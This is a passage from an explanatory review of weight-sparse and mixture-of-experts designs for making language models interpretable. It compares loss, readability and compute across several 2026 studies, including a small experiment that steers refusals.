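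Better software has helped only a little so far. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that no existing program for sparse matrix multiplication beat the dense version when about half the weights were zero, so they designed a new storage format. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports speedups of up to about 20% for sparse models with billions of parameters. Gains of this size close little of a hundredfold gap, and Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not close it, because wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space that a dense design uses for arithmetic.

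#### How size changes the trade-off

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. A larger model can improve both. If a matrix 1,000 wide has 10,000 nonzero weights, each neuron has 10 connections on average. In a matrix 2,000 wide with the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has five on average, and there are four times as many possible connections to choose from during training. Gao and colleagues found that widening their models in this way lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller.

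Making models larger could therefore make them both more capable and more readable, but it would take a lot of computation. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters on every token. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) listed this limit and the computation needed for training as unsolved problems.

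### Working from existing dense models

One way to avoid the extra compute is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention or feed-forward step, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's vector into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also runs text through part of one model, switches to the other at a bridge, and pushes the final prediction towards the dense model's.

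They tested bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they took a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single mark. When they translated this change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a channel that distinguishes "while True", which needs a colon after it, from "return True", which doesn't. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

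These preliminary results show that the two models represent a few features in compatible ways, but not that the dense model follows the same steps as the sparse circuit. Researchers can already steer dense models without a sparse model, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. Bridges would be more useful if researchers could use a sparse circuit to predict when a dense model will fail. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on text that involves refusal or deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.

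*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each matrix W in the dense model as a product AB of two matrices with many zeros, without using a second model. Between the two matrices is a row of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs, so researchers can treat the units as parts of a circuit.

Converting all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small with this method gave a loss of 3.44 after brief fine-tuning. A model trained with sparse weights from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion. Both models were only about 68% sparse, with about one weight in three nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.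 The method also worked on Qwen3.5-27B, but only on a single matrix.

Circuits in dense models may also be easier to isolate than this work assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits traced through language models' ordinary feed-forward neurons were as sparse as those traced through the features of sparse autoencoders.

### Combining readability with cheap computation

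Limiting how many neurons are active is a milder constraint than removing their connections. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at once. A language model described 100 of these neurons, then used its descriptions to predict whether a passage would activate them. It was correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

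The dense model matched that loss with layers one eighth as wide. The sparse model must compute all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, so its feed-forward layers need roughly four times as much arithmetic as the dense model's. That is far less than a factor of 100, but the model is tiny and the researchers measured readability differently.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes MoWE, a design meant to be both readable and efficient to run. Each layer has 768 small experts and runs 38 of them on each token. In a standard MoE layer, every expert can change every entry of the token's vector, but in MoWE each expert writes to one entry, which no other expert in that layer can change. This fixes all but one in 768 of the layer's output weights at zero, in a regular pattern that still lets the chip skip idle experts.

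They trained each design on 10 billion tokens of science text and code. To measure readability, they had a language model describe what activates an entry of the layer's output, then scored how much better that description fitted new passages than a description borrowed from another entry. A perfect score is 1.

| Design | Total parameters | Loss | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
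| MoWE | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard MoE | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |

MoWE was more readable and slightly more capable than a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token. But it lowered the loss by only 0.035, about 15% of the 0.232 reduction from standard routing. Part of that gap comes from the standard model having more parameters and doing 3% more arithmetic. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside experts are relatively clean. The standard model's low readability does not contradict this, because this test looked at the experts' combined output. MoWE's readability advantage may come partly from how rarely each entry changes, since the experts write to only about 5% of entries on any token.

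Mankash and colleagues also tested whether they could control when the model refuses. They built a detector for requests about making explosives and, when it fired, added seven stored values to the model's vectors. The model's next word then began a refusal for 99 of 100 dangerous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. With the same procedure, the dense model began refusing only 2 of the dangerous requests. The comparison is biased towards MoWE, because a dense model's refusal direction can spread over every entry and seven values may capture little of it. The test also covered only one word of each reply, from a small model without safety training.

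So far, sparsity that makes a model readable has yielded less capability for the same computation than leaving experts idle. MoWE, a readable design, can beat a dense model at equal computation, but a developer who wants the most capable model for the money would still choose standard routing. Gao and colleagues hope to build mixture-of-experts models whose experts have mostly zero weights. They suggest that leaving some experts idle could let a model keep more nonzero weights before its concepts start to overlap, but they have not yet reported training such a model.
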